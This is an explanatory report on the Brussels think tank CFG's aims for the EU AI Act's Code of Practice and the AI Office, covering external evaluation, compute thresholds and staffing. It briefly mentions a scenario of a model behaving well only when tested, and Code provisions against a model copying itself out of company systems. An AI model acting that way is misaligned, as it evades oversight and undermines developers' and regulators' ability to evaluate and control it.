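# The Centre for Future Generations and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

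## What is the Centre for Future Generations, and what was it trying to influence?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that advises policymakers, mainly in European Union institutions, on new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Philanthropic foundations pay for most of its work, and it is listed in the EU's register of lobbyists. Between 2023 and 2025, the EU completed its AI Act and drew up a Code of Practice to go with it. The voluntary Code sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products. CFG wanted strong duties for the most capable of these models, testing by outsiders, and a regulator able to enforce the rules.

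### The organisation and its money

CFG was previously called the International Center for Future Generations. According to its *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot launched the organisation in March 2021, and it hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam a year later. It opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, three months before the EU's institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act.

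CFG's seed money came from two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka. Dreamery, a vehicle for Schuurman's philanthropy, pledged €2 million a year for the first five years. In 2023 CFG ruled out all corporate donations and government grants, but it has since loosened that rule. Under its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), which the board approved in November 2025, CFG refuses only money from political parties and "primary funding" from governments and corporations, and it welcomes grants from research agencies and public institutions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency already funds a CFG project on the governance of solar geoengineering. *Funding principles* lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among CFG's supporters, but no AI company. It also discloses that Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European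 level.

By 2025 CFG had outgrown its seed funding. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent €7,282,136 that year against an income of €5.58 million, and covered the shortfall of about €1.7 million from its reserves. It had 35 full-time equivalent staff. These figures include its programmes on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as advanced AI. The report breaks spending down by type of cost, not by programme, so it doesn't show how much went to AI.

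### The two tiers of duties and the Code

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Article 53 applies to all providers, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and give information to companies that build products on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

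Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the European Commission once it learns that a model in development will fall into this class.

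Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but doesn't specify how much testing is enough, whether outsiders should do any of it, or what should follow from a bad result. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details. The Code of July 2025 has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. As the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the Code is non-binding and helps providers demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. For a provider that signs, the wording of the safety chapter largely determines what the Act means in practice. An organisation that wanted external evaluation, the testing of models by people independent of their provider, therefore had good reason to care about that wording.

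The AI Office began with a public consultation in summer 2024. Think tanks could reply, and some published their replies, such as the Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* (2024). Independent chairs and vice-chairs then led four working groups and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May but appeared on 10 July 2025. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* attributes the delay to "substantive disagreements between stakeholders".

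That left providers about three weeks before the duties applied on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not impose fines, and the AI Office instead held technical discussions with providers about their compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include access to models for evaluation and the power to impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission set a later compliance deadline, 2 August 2027, for models that were on the market before August 2025.

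Outsiders could answer the consultation and also apply to take part in the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and nearly 400 organisations were approved. Other sources give different totals, with nearly 1,000 stakeholders in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and over 1,400 in Deloitte's account. These figures probably count different stages of the process. Approved organisations could join the working groups or follow the plenary as observers, and both groups could comment in writing. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked for comments by 30 March 2025 through a survey sent to participants and observers.

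Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory regards as privileged access. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, another think tank, conceded that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

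CFG has no known published comment on any of the three drafts. This is weak evidence that it did not comment, since a comment sent through the survey might not have been made public. But CFG also does not list a role in the drafting among its 2025 achievements.

### What registered lobbying means

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. Charities, trade associations and think tanks register alongside companies, so being listed does not imply paying clients or a commercial interest. Each organisation publishes information about its activities and resources and accepts a code of conduct, and anyone can complain to the Register if they think an organisation has broken the code. Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, describes the system in *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) as voluntary and its sanctions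 as weak. But organisations have a strong practical reason to join, because since December 2024 more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists, as Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, explains in *Who really has the EU's ear?*.

The entry for The Future Society, a comparable nonprofit that also works on AI governance, gives an idea of what the register contains. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a page in a database that two campaign groups run using the register's data, shows a first registration in September 2018, four people who lobby, seven high-level meetings with the Commission, and a list of laws the organisation targets, including the AI Liability Directive.

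CFG gives its registration number, 286697151251-49, in its annual report and on its website. It does not state in the annual report or the policy plan when it first registered, which laws it named, how many lobbyists it declared or which Commission officials it met about AI. In the annual report, CFG identifies only one Commission office that met with it, the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, and the subject was biotechnology.

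Since the register changed its format in September 2021, NGOs and think tanks have not had to state a lobbying budget. Non-commercial organisations report their total budget instead. LobbyFacts, for example, has no cost figure for the European Youth Forum, although it counts 47 meetings between the Forum and the Commission. In Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a tool for searching the register, Transparency International EU warns that this makes comparisons with companies misleading, because only a fraction of such a budget goes to EU lobbying. CFG's €7.28 million is its total budget, which also pays for neurotechnology research and climate workshops.

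The list of meetings may also be incomplete, because until December 2024 only Commissioners, their cabinet members and directors-general had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission then extended the duty to all management staff, which added about 1,100 officials, according to Transparency International EU in *New data, more corporate access?*. The managers who ran the AI Office from day to day ranked below director-general, so they had no duty to publish any meetings with CFG during the summer consultation of 2024 or around the first draft that November. The same applied to officials at that level during the last months of negotiation on the Act. A short list of meetings for those years would therefore be weak evidence that there was little contact.

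### How much of CFG's AI work concerned the Code

CFG's annual report for 2025 does not mention the Code of Practice, and its calendar of highlights has no item for July, when the final text came out. The report mentions the AI Act twice, once as a law that CFG tracks and once as an example of the legislation that keeps Brussels busy.

CFG features a different kind of AI work. In January 2025 it published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a proposed international institute, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, that would take charge of potentially dangerous AI research under democratic oversight. CFG promoted the idea at events in Brussels and Washington. In June it published *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, a set of five scenarios for the coming decade. CFG also features work on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across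 most kinds of mental work, and an Enforcement Tracker that follows how the EU applies its digital laws.

Timing might explain the omission from the annual report, which CFG's chief executive, Thomas Lingard, signed in July 2026, after the people behind most of this AI work had left. Such reports are partly meant to promote the work that remains. Timing is a weaker explanation for the policy plan, which the board approved in November 2025, four months after the Code appeared. The plan has nine entries for the year's main activities, and none of them is the Code. For 2026 CFG planned an AI programme centred on the CERN for AI. The AI team was also small, and CFG's *Advanced AI* page once listed eight people, three of them with "policy" in their job titles. The Code was probably a side concern for CFG in 2025. Neither the report nor the plan covers 2023 or 2024, when the Act was still being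 negotiated and drafting of the Code began.

CFG does not claim in its annual report or policy plan to have changed the Code. It does claim influence elsewhere. In the annual report, it writes that its blueprint for a CERN for AI "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had raised the idea in 2024, and by CFG's own account it wrote both of its full-length reports on the subject after that. CFG may well have added detail to the proposal and kept attention on it, which is a smaller achievement than putting it on the agenda. CFG makes a more specific claim that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of CFG's thinking on AI and jobs. It also prints praise from people it has worked with. One of them, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, commends CFG's use of foresight in digital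 policy.

### The move to Arq

The team that did this work is no longer at CFG. In an undated notice, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, CFG announced that its board had decided to move the existing AI portfolio into a new foundation, Arq, with its own finances and management. Max Reddel, who joined CFG in November 2022 and had directed its AI programme, would lead Arq. CFG said it would continue to work on AI. The notice contains further claims of influence, including citations in official EU strategies and regular private briefings for senior policymakers, but again does not mention the Code.

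The move most likely happened between December 2025 and June 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), published jointly by CFG and the research organisation RAND Europe, still listed Reddel, Daan Juijn and David Janků at CFG in December 2025. By June 2026 Juijn was Arq's director of research. *Future-Proofing Europe*, an event announcement by Brussels AGI Collective, lists Janků at Arq as well.

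Arq is not known to have issued a statement on the Code in its own name. The nearest thing is *Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional scenario in which Europe loses control of its future because it reacts too slowly to AI. Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, both former members of CFG's AI team and now at Arq, helped write it, and Arq gave limited funding for costs such as the website and translation. *Europe 2031* expresses strong support for the Code and the expert-led process that produced it. It was written in a personal capacity eleven months after the final text, so it endorses the finished Code and is not evidence of what CFG asked for during the drafting.

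## What did it want the rules to require of the most powerful models?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wanted outsiders to examine the most powerful AI models before training began and again before release. It argued for this in two texts in 2024, before drafting of the Code started. *The EU AI Act*, an essay first published in Tech Policy Press, came out after the Council of the EU approved the Act on 21 May 2024. *Advanced AI: Technical State of Play* is a longer CFG paper by Daan Juijn. These texts are the best evidence of what CFG wanted from the Code, because it has no known comment on the drafts.

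### Why companies' own tests would not be enough

CFG wanted duties at the level of the model because a company that builds a product on somebody else's model has limited control over how the product behaves, which the original training largely determines. One model can also be used in hundreds of products, and their number was likely to grow faster than enforcement agencies could keep up with. CFG praised the EU for keeping model-level duties in the Act despite heavy lobbying.

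CFG backed the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for identifying the riskiest models, which it thought possibly imperfect but the best mechanism available. *State of Play* gave CFG's reasons for relying on computing power, or compute. Chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, only a few firms design and make them, large data centres are hard to hide, and compute is fairly easy to measure. Compute is also loosely correlated with capability. The amount used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010. But better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

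As CFG read the Act, a company would test its own model, check its own cybersecurity and report the results to the AI Office. If the company did this badly, the Office could demand access for an outside evaluation, order further safeguards, impose fines or, at worst, take the model off the EU market. CFG warned that the codes of practice would leave this arrangement unchanged and "rely entirely on self-reported risk mitigation".

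CFG thought this would probably be enough for models of GPT-4's generation. These models were fragile, mostly could not plan long tasks, and typically provided no information more dangerous than what a Google search could find. Reasonably powerful models without safeguards were already circulating online and had not caused mayhem.

Correcting a problem after release works only if the damage done by then is small or reversible, and CFG doubted that this would hold for later models. *State of Play* gave two scenarios. In one, a company trains a model with about ten times the compute used for GPT-4, purely for research, and so has no reporting duties. The model is stolen near the end of training and posted online. Nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards, and the AI Office may never learn who trained the model. In the other, a model learns to behave well only when it is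 being tested. It reaches billions of users through existing products and could do large-scale harm within days.

CFG concluded that the EU should require third-party evaluation before development and again before deployment. Evaluators would check whether the company's security was good enough to prevent theft, and whether its plans for alignment (making the model behave as intended) were adequate for the capabilities it expected. They would also look for dangerous capabilities during training.

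The argument supports some of these checks better than others. An evaluator can inspect access controls and data centres before training starts. Judging an alignment plan at that stage depends on knowing what the model will be able to do, and CFG wrote in *State of Play* that developers cannot reliably predict which skills extra compute will bring. CFG also argued that companies cannot assess their own risks because no science of safe AI exists. If so, outside evaluators lack that science too, and can offer independence but not a better way to measure risk.

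A year later, Johannes Nagel, Marius Lindegaard and Jakob Graabak made a fuller case for independent evaluation in CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* (2025). They pointed out that developers do most evaluations themselves, which is a clear conflict of interest. Outside evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access also have a reason to go easy on it. CFG proposed an evaluation industry independent of developers and backed by enforceable rules, and compared it to financial auditing.

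### A third tier and oversight of compute

In *State of Play*, CFG proposed a third class of general-purpose models, above the existing class of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be presumed to belong to the new class. Training on that scale needed a cluster of roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing over $500 million, so the duties would fall on only a handful of companies. The Commission could raise the threshold if algorithms improved slowly and society became better at coping with capable models.

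For the most powerful models, CFG suggested outside checks on security and alignment before development. It also suggested that AI Office staff work on the company's premises during training, test intermediate versions of the model for dangerous capabilities, and evaluate it extensively before release. CFG offered these as possible requirements and wanted policymakers to weigh them against the burden they would create.

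Because amending the Act would take time, CFG called the codes of practice "an excellent temporary opportunity" to add pre-development safeguards for models above 10^26 operations. This is the closest thing to a documented CFG request about the Code's content.

A threshold is hard to enforce if regulators do not know who is training which models. CFG therefore proposed that governments record the location and owner of every very large computing cluster, meaning one that has fast connections between its chips and can perform more than 10^20 operations a second. They would also record who was running or planning any training run above 10^26 operations, and where. Each government would collect this information in its own territory and share only high-level findings with the others. The EU and the United States would start, and other G7 countries could join later.

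CFG took these thresholds from US Executive Order 14110. The order's reporting duties, unlike the AI Act's, also covered training runs for research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the American rules CFG had hoped to build on.

In *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, CFG recommended that the EU invest in hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, which are controls built into AI chips that could let governments verify how others use the chips. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear activities. CFG acknowledged that the technology was unproven, that users might find ways around it, and that there would be little demand for it without international rules. The report is about EU investment and does not mention the Code, although CFG finished it no earlier than April 2025, when the chairs were working on the Code's final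 text.

### How the forecasts fared

CFG's case depended on models improving quickly, and on the whole they did. It repeated a rumour that GPT-5 would appear by the end of 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until August 2025. CFG also predicted, probably correctly, that companies would release models trained with more than 10^26 operations before the Act's duties applied. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with more than that.

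CFG thought that models one or two generations after GPT-4 might be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own or pose serious challenges for biosecurity. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. That November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in a hacking campaign. Neither case is the catastrophe CFG feared, but both support its view that the risks of GPT-4's generation were a poor guide to the risks of later models. Its forecast of models with up to 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute depended on a supercomputer planned for 2028 at the earliest, so nobody can judge it yet.

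### What the final Code requires

CFG was wrong to say that the Code itself rests entirely on self-assessment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. Signatories must carry out the full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market, so this largely meets CFG's request for outside evaluation before deployment.

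Evaluators get access, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also get adequate computing power and enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. After release, the provider must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CFG had not asked for evaluation after release in either of its 2024 texts.

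One of the two exceptions lets a provider skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A substantially more capable model should fail this test, so the exception mostly covers the models that worried CFG least. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes it as covering models "already proven comparably safe". That makes the test sound stricter than it is, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

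The other exception applies when a provider has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The provider must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty, but it may still release the model. This exception could matter, since in 2025 CFG described third-party evaluation as an emerging sector.

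In both cases the provider decides that the exception applies and justifies this in a report to the AI Office. It usually submits the report only by the time the model goes on the market, and can sometimes submit the full version up to 15 business days later. So some of the self-reporting that CFG criticised remains. The provider also chooses its evaluator. Samwald and colleagues rule out evaluators that depend financially on the provider or whose conclusions the provider controls, but an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again still has a reason to be lenient.

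The chapter meets much of CFG's request on security. Signatories must protect a model throughout its development, which covers the theft near the end of training that CFG described. They must encrypt the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), restrict access to them, keep a register of every device that stores them, and run background checks on staff. They must guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems, and against outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million.

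CFG also feared theft by rogue states, which can spend far more. The chapter does not list states among the attackers that every signatory must guard against, and leaves providers to identify "other expected threat actors". CFG wanted an outside security check, but the chapter requires independent validation only if a provider's own expertise is inadequate.

The Code does not require the outside evaluation before training that CFG requested. During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of training compute, and they don't have to involve outsiders. They may continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached. The AI Office receives the company's safety framework, in some cases before training ends, but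 the Code does not place AI Office staff on the company's premises.

The chapter also has no extra duties for models above 10^26 operations and no register of clusters or training runs. A voluntary code for companies could not have set up an agreement between governments. It can also do little about CFG's example of a model trained only for research, because the Act does not cover one.

Where the chapter matches CFG's requests, the match does not show that CFG caused it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and many others also wanted outside evaluation. In June 2025 a coalition wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for mandatory third-party testing, as CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn Against Industry Pressure* reports. The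 letter had over 40 signatories, including Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. It is not known whether CFG signed.

### Industry's objection: too heavy, and beyond the Act

Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital-industry associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, and said its reporting duties were still too cumbersome. Other critics argued that the rules went beyond the Act and could stifle innovation, according to techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025).

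CFG argued that a company that spends $100 million on training a model, as OpenAI did on GPT-4, can afford an outside evaluation. This is convincing on cost, but CFG did not address delay. A 20-day public call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight working weeks, a long time in a market where rivals release new models every few months. A company can avoid most of the delay by looking for evaluators while the model is still in training, as the chapter encourages.

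The complaint about scope is harder for CFG to answer because CFG partly agreed with it. CFG wrote in its essay that external evaluations and safeguards before development "haven't yet made it into the AI Act", so it wanted the EU to amend the Act. A critic could fairly question whether a code that explains the Act can contain measures the Act leaves out.

The objection to requiring evaluation before release has a reasonable answer. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, and recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions independent external testing as one way to do so. Providers can also decline to sign the Code and show compliance by other means. But the recital mentions internal testing too, so the Act allows outside evaluation but less clearly requires it.

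The Act provides a much weaker basis for outside approval of a company's plans before training, which may be one reason the Code does not require it. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently by the chapter's drafters, refers to "challenging legal constraints" without specifying them.

### Rights groups' objection: the wrong risks

Civil society groups complained instead that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They wrote this in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act raised a similar alarm, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On this view, the Code put speculative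 disasters ahead of harms that people already suffer.

CFG's 2024 proposals are open to the same criticism. They had evaluators check security, alignment and dangerous capabilities, and did not list discrimination or privacy. But in its essay on the Act, CFG cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a reason for strict rules on AI in sensitive sectors and called for a ban on automated decision-making in migration. It seems to have expected other parts of the Act to deal with present harms like these. Its 2025 report did include bias detection in the work of its proposed evaluation industry.

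The final text partly addressed the complaint. When signatories list the risks their model might pose, they must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But only four risks automatically count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Any other risk must meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires it to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much discrimination by AI doesn't depend on such capabilities, so a provider may have grounds to leave it out.

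Rights groups and CFG had less reason to disagree about outside evaluation, which can test whether a model discriminates as well as whether it helps with weapons. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS welcomes the Code's independent testing but regrets that the final text lacks a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation.

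## What did it want the AI Office to become?

CFG wanted the AI Office to be a fast-moving technical regulator, staffed by people who had worked on the most advanced AI models. The Office has to decide whether a model poses systemic risk and whether a provider's report on its own model is sound. An official who has never tested such a model may not notice that a report omits the most important test.

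In its essay on the AI Act, CFG warned that unclear rules and weak enforcement could make the law "a paper tiger". It wanted the AI Office to work like a start-up inside government, and complained that it looked more like existing Commission units under a new name. The first appointments support the complaint. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reports that Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office, which opened on 29 May 2024. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in the Commission's digital department, took over the regulatory unit. The head of AI safety and the lead scientific adviser had still not been appointed that June, and those two posts probably needed technical expertise the most.

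### Pay, priorities and foresight

CFG wrote in the essay that private companies paid up to ten times as much as the Office for technical roles. *State of Play* put pay at upwards of $400,000 a year at the large AI companies and €50,000 to €60,000 at the Office, which implies a somewhat smaller gap. CFG wanted the Office to hire leading experts even if that meant paying them far more than their colleagues, though it recognised that this would be politically difficult. It also suggested drawing on universities, civil society and the new companies that test AI systems, for example to develop benchmarks.

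CFG expected the Office to be understaffed and roughly estimated by how much. It estimated that Nvidia was selling about four million advanced AI chips a year. Training GPT-4 had taken the equivalent of fewer than 10,000, so a year's output could in theory train 400 such models. Companies would train bigger models and use many chips for other work, but CFG thought that more than 100 models with systemic risk might still appear in 2026. The Office planned to have about 100 staff by the end of 2025. If 20 of them were technology specialists, and half of those worked on enforcement and evaluation, ten people might have to oversee more than 100 models.

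CFG called these projections very rough and asked the Commission to make better ones from its own data. The number of models is the weakest part, and CFG conceded that it could be much lower if a few companies came to dominate or if each released only one very capable model a year. The ratio also counts every model as a separate job, although a company can cover several models with one safety framework.

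While staff were scarce, CFG wanted the Office to examine the riskiest models first, which it assumed were those trained with the most compute. Evaluators would spend most of their time on a handful of models and give the rest only a shallow check. CFG acknowledged that this approach had a drawback, since a smaller model can do widespread harm once it is built into products with millions of users.

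Its other main proposal was a foresight unit inside the Office. The unit would draw up scenarios for the growth of compute, then work with academics and civil society on the capabilities and risks that each scenario might bring. The Office could use the results to decide whom to hire and which evaluations to prepare. CFG pointed out that the EU had already had to substantially rewrite the AI Act when general-purpose models became popular. It thought AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could force another rewrite. CFG suggested that if it was too late to give the Office a formal foresight task, the Office could do the work as part of its existing duty to monitor AI markets and technologies.

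### The lead scientific adviser

The Commission first looked for its scientific adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Two members of CFG's AI team, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The article is undated, but they wrote it more than 100 days into the Office's setup and referred to a proposal Commission President von der Leyen had made "in July", which places it in about autumn 2024.

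Their case was that without a well-qualified scientist as adviser, the Office would struggle to attract others. They thought it highly unlikely that any EU institution already employed such a person, since a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company.

Petropoulos and Reddel contrasted the Office with the AI safety institutes that the UK and the US had set up to study advanced models. Within three months of its founding, the UK institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. The US institute had made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety. Both institutes treated hiring such people as a measure of their own performance.

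The argument for an open search is strong, because the Commission could still have chosen an insider who turned out to be the best candidate. But Petropoulos and Reddel did not consider what an insider might offer, such as knowing how to get a decision through the Commission. They also did not discuss the conflict of interest that can arise when a regulator hires from the companies it supervises. In *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*, Maria Koomen and Raegan MacDonald of CFG's governance team named similar dangers, corporate capture and a lack of independence, among the things that weaken regulators.

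Petropoulos and Reddel also questioned the design of the Office. Its mandate had grown to include regulation, safety, robotics, innovation policy and "AI for societal good", and they thought many of these aims conflicted. If the Commission failed to fill the two senior posts with suitable people, they wrote, it might have to reconsider whether one organisation should do all of this. They added that if its internal rules excluded outside scientists, the Office might have to confine itself to regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to a new institution, the "CERN for AI" that von der Leyen had proposed. CFG recommended its own blueprint for a CERN for AI in its 2025 *Response to the European Commission's call for evidence*.

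A separate institute would not have solved the staffing problem. The Office would still have needed people able to evaluate models, and the institute would have competed with it for the same small group. Petropoulos and Reddel accepted that a new body "would not change the fundamentals".

The Commission advertised the adviser's post with a deadline in December 2024. According to Euronews (2025), the adviser would lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, especially the testing and evaluation of models. The post was still empty a year after the deadline, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). It has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific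 Advisor at The AI Office*.

Abate is the kind of outside scientist CFG had asked for, though the university's announcement mentions no experience at an AI company. There is no evidence that the article changed the Commission's mind. Delescluse, who became head of AI safety in December 2025, is further from what CFG wanted because he comes from two decades of work in digital policy.

### How fair was the comparison with the UK?

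According to CFG figures in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the UK institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, so the UK institute had about two and a half times as much. Transformer does not say what period or costs either sum covers, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

In August 2025 the UK institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office had more than 125, but they were spread across units that also dealt with robotics, health and the promotion of AI. It had recruited 27 technology specialists in its two hiring rounds of 2024. Comparing total headcount therefore understates the UK's lead in research on advanced models.

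The UK institute, however, does not enforce any law. It can choose which models to study, whereas the Office has to supervise every provider within the Act's scope and needs lawyers and case handlers as well as scientists. The Office would therefore need more staff than the institute to study models as closely, but its enforcement powers give it leverage over providers that the institute lacks. CFG used the UK as an example of how to hire, and the legal difference matters less for that purpose.

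Nationality is a bigger problem for the comparison. The UK institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, while Commission staff must be EU citizens. That rules out most American, British, Canadian and Chinese researchers, and neither higher pay nor a start-up culture would change it. Transformer also reported pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, though this is not a formal quota. In *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for the Office, the Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them.

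The Office also faced obstacles of the kind CFG had described. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies could earn seven figures. The Office still recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

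### Staffing since 2024

The Office was small at first but has grown a good deal. According to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), it had about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only around 30 worked on the AI Act. Voss, who had worked on the Act in Parliament, wanted more than 200 people in the regulation and safety units alone by the end of 2025. CFG cited his appeal in spring 2025 in its *Enforcement spotlight*, a regular review of how the EU applies its digital laws.

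The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to the latest official figures. Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, gave these figures to Parliament in 2026, before the enforcement powers began (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 people in the evaluation unit. The two counts may have used different dates or definitions. On either count, the unit is much bigger than the ten specialists CFG had feared, but much smaller than the UK institute.

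In its July call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission expects to fill about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027 if the budget allows. The contracts run for one year at first and for six at most, which is unlikely to tempt many people away from AI companies. In September eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech website AI Founders. The article does not name the think tanks, so it is unclear whether CFG was one of them.

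The Commission has gone further on outside expertise. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission says most of them work in academia. That October it called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. The AI Act provides for such a panel, so CFG's essay had little to do with its creation.

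The Office has no foresight unit. The Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, none with foresight in its title. A planned AI Observatory will track trends and the effects of AI in particular sectors, which is closer to measuring adoption than to anticipating new risks. But the Office seems to be doing some of the work CFG had in mind. The July call is for specialists in forecasting, horizon scanning and scenario analysis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body. This resembles CFG's fallback of doing foresight as part of monitoring.

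### An enforcement agency and a tracker

In the longer term, CFG hoped the Office would take on more of the Act's enforcement, including the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, which national authorities mainly enforce. CFG thought the Office might eventually become the core of an independent agency enforcing several EU digital laws. It raised the idea of an agency again in its 2025 submission to the Commission and once more that autumn.

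CFG was less consistent about the steps towards this goal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to centralise more oversight in the AI Office as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In the autumn edition of *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), CFG listed this among changes that might undermine the Act's protections, although its 2024 essay had recommended something similar. CFG may have objected to the package as a whole, which also loosened several duties, or it may have wanted a central enforcer independent of the Commission.

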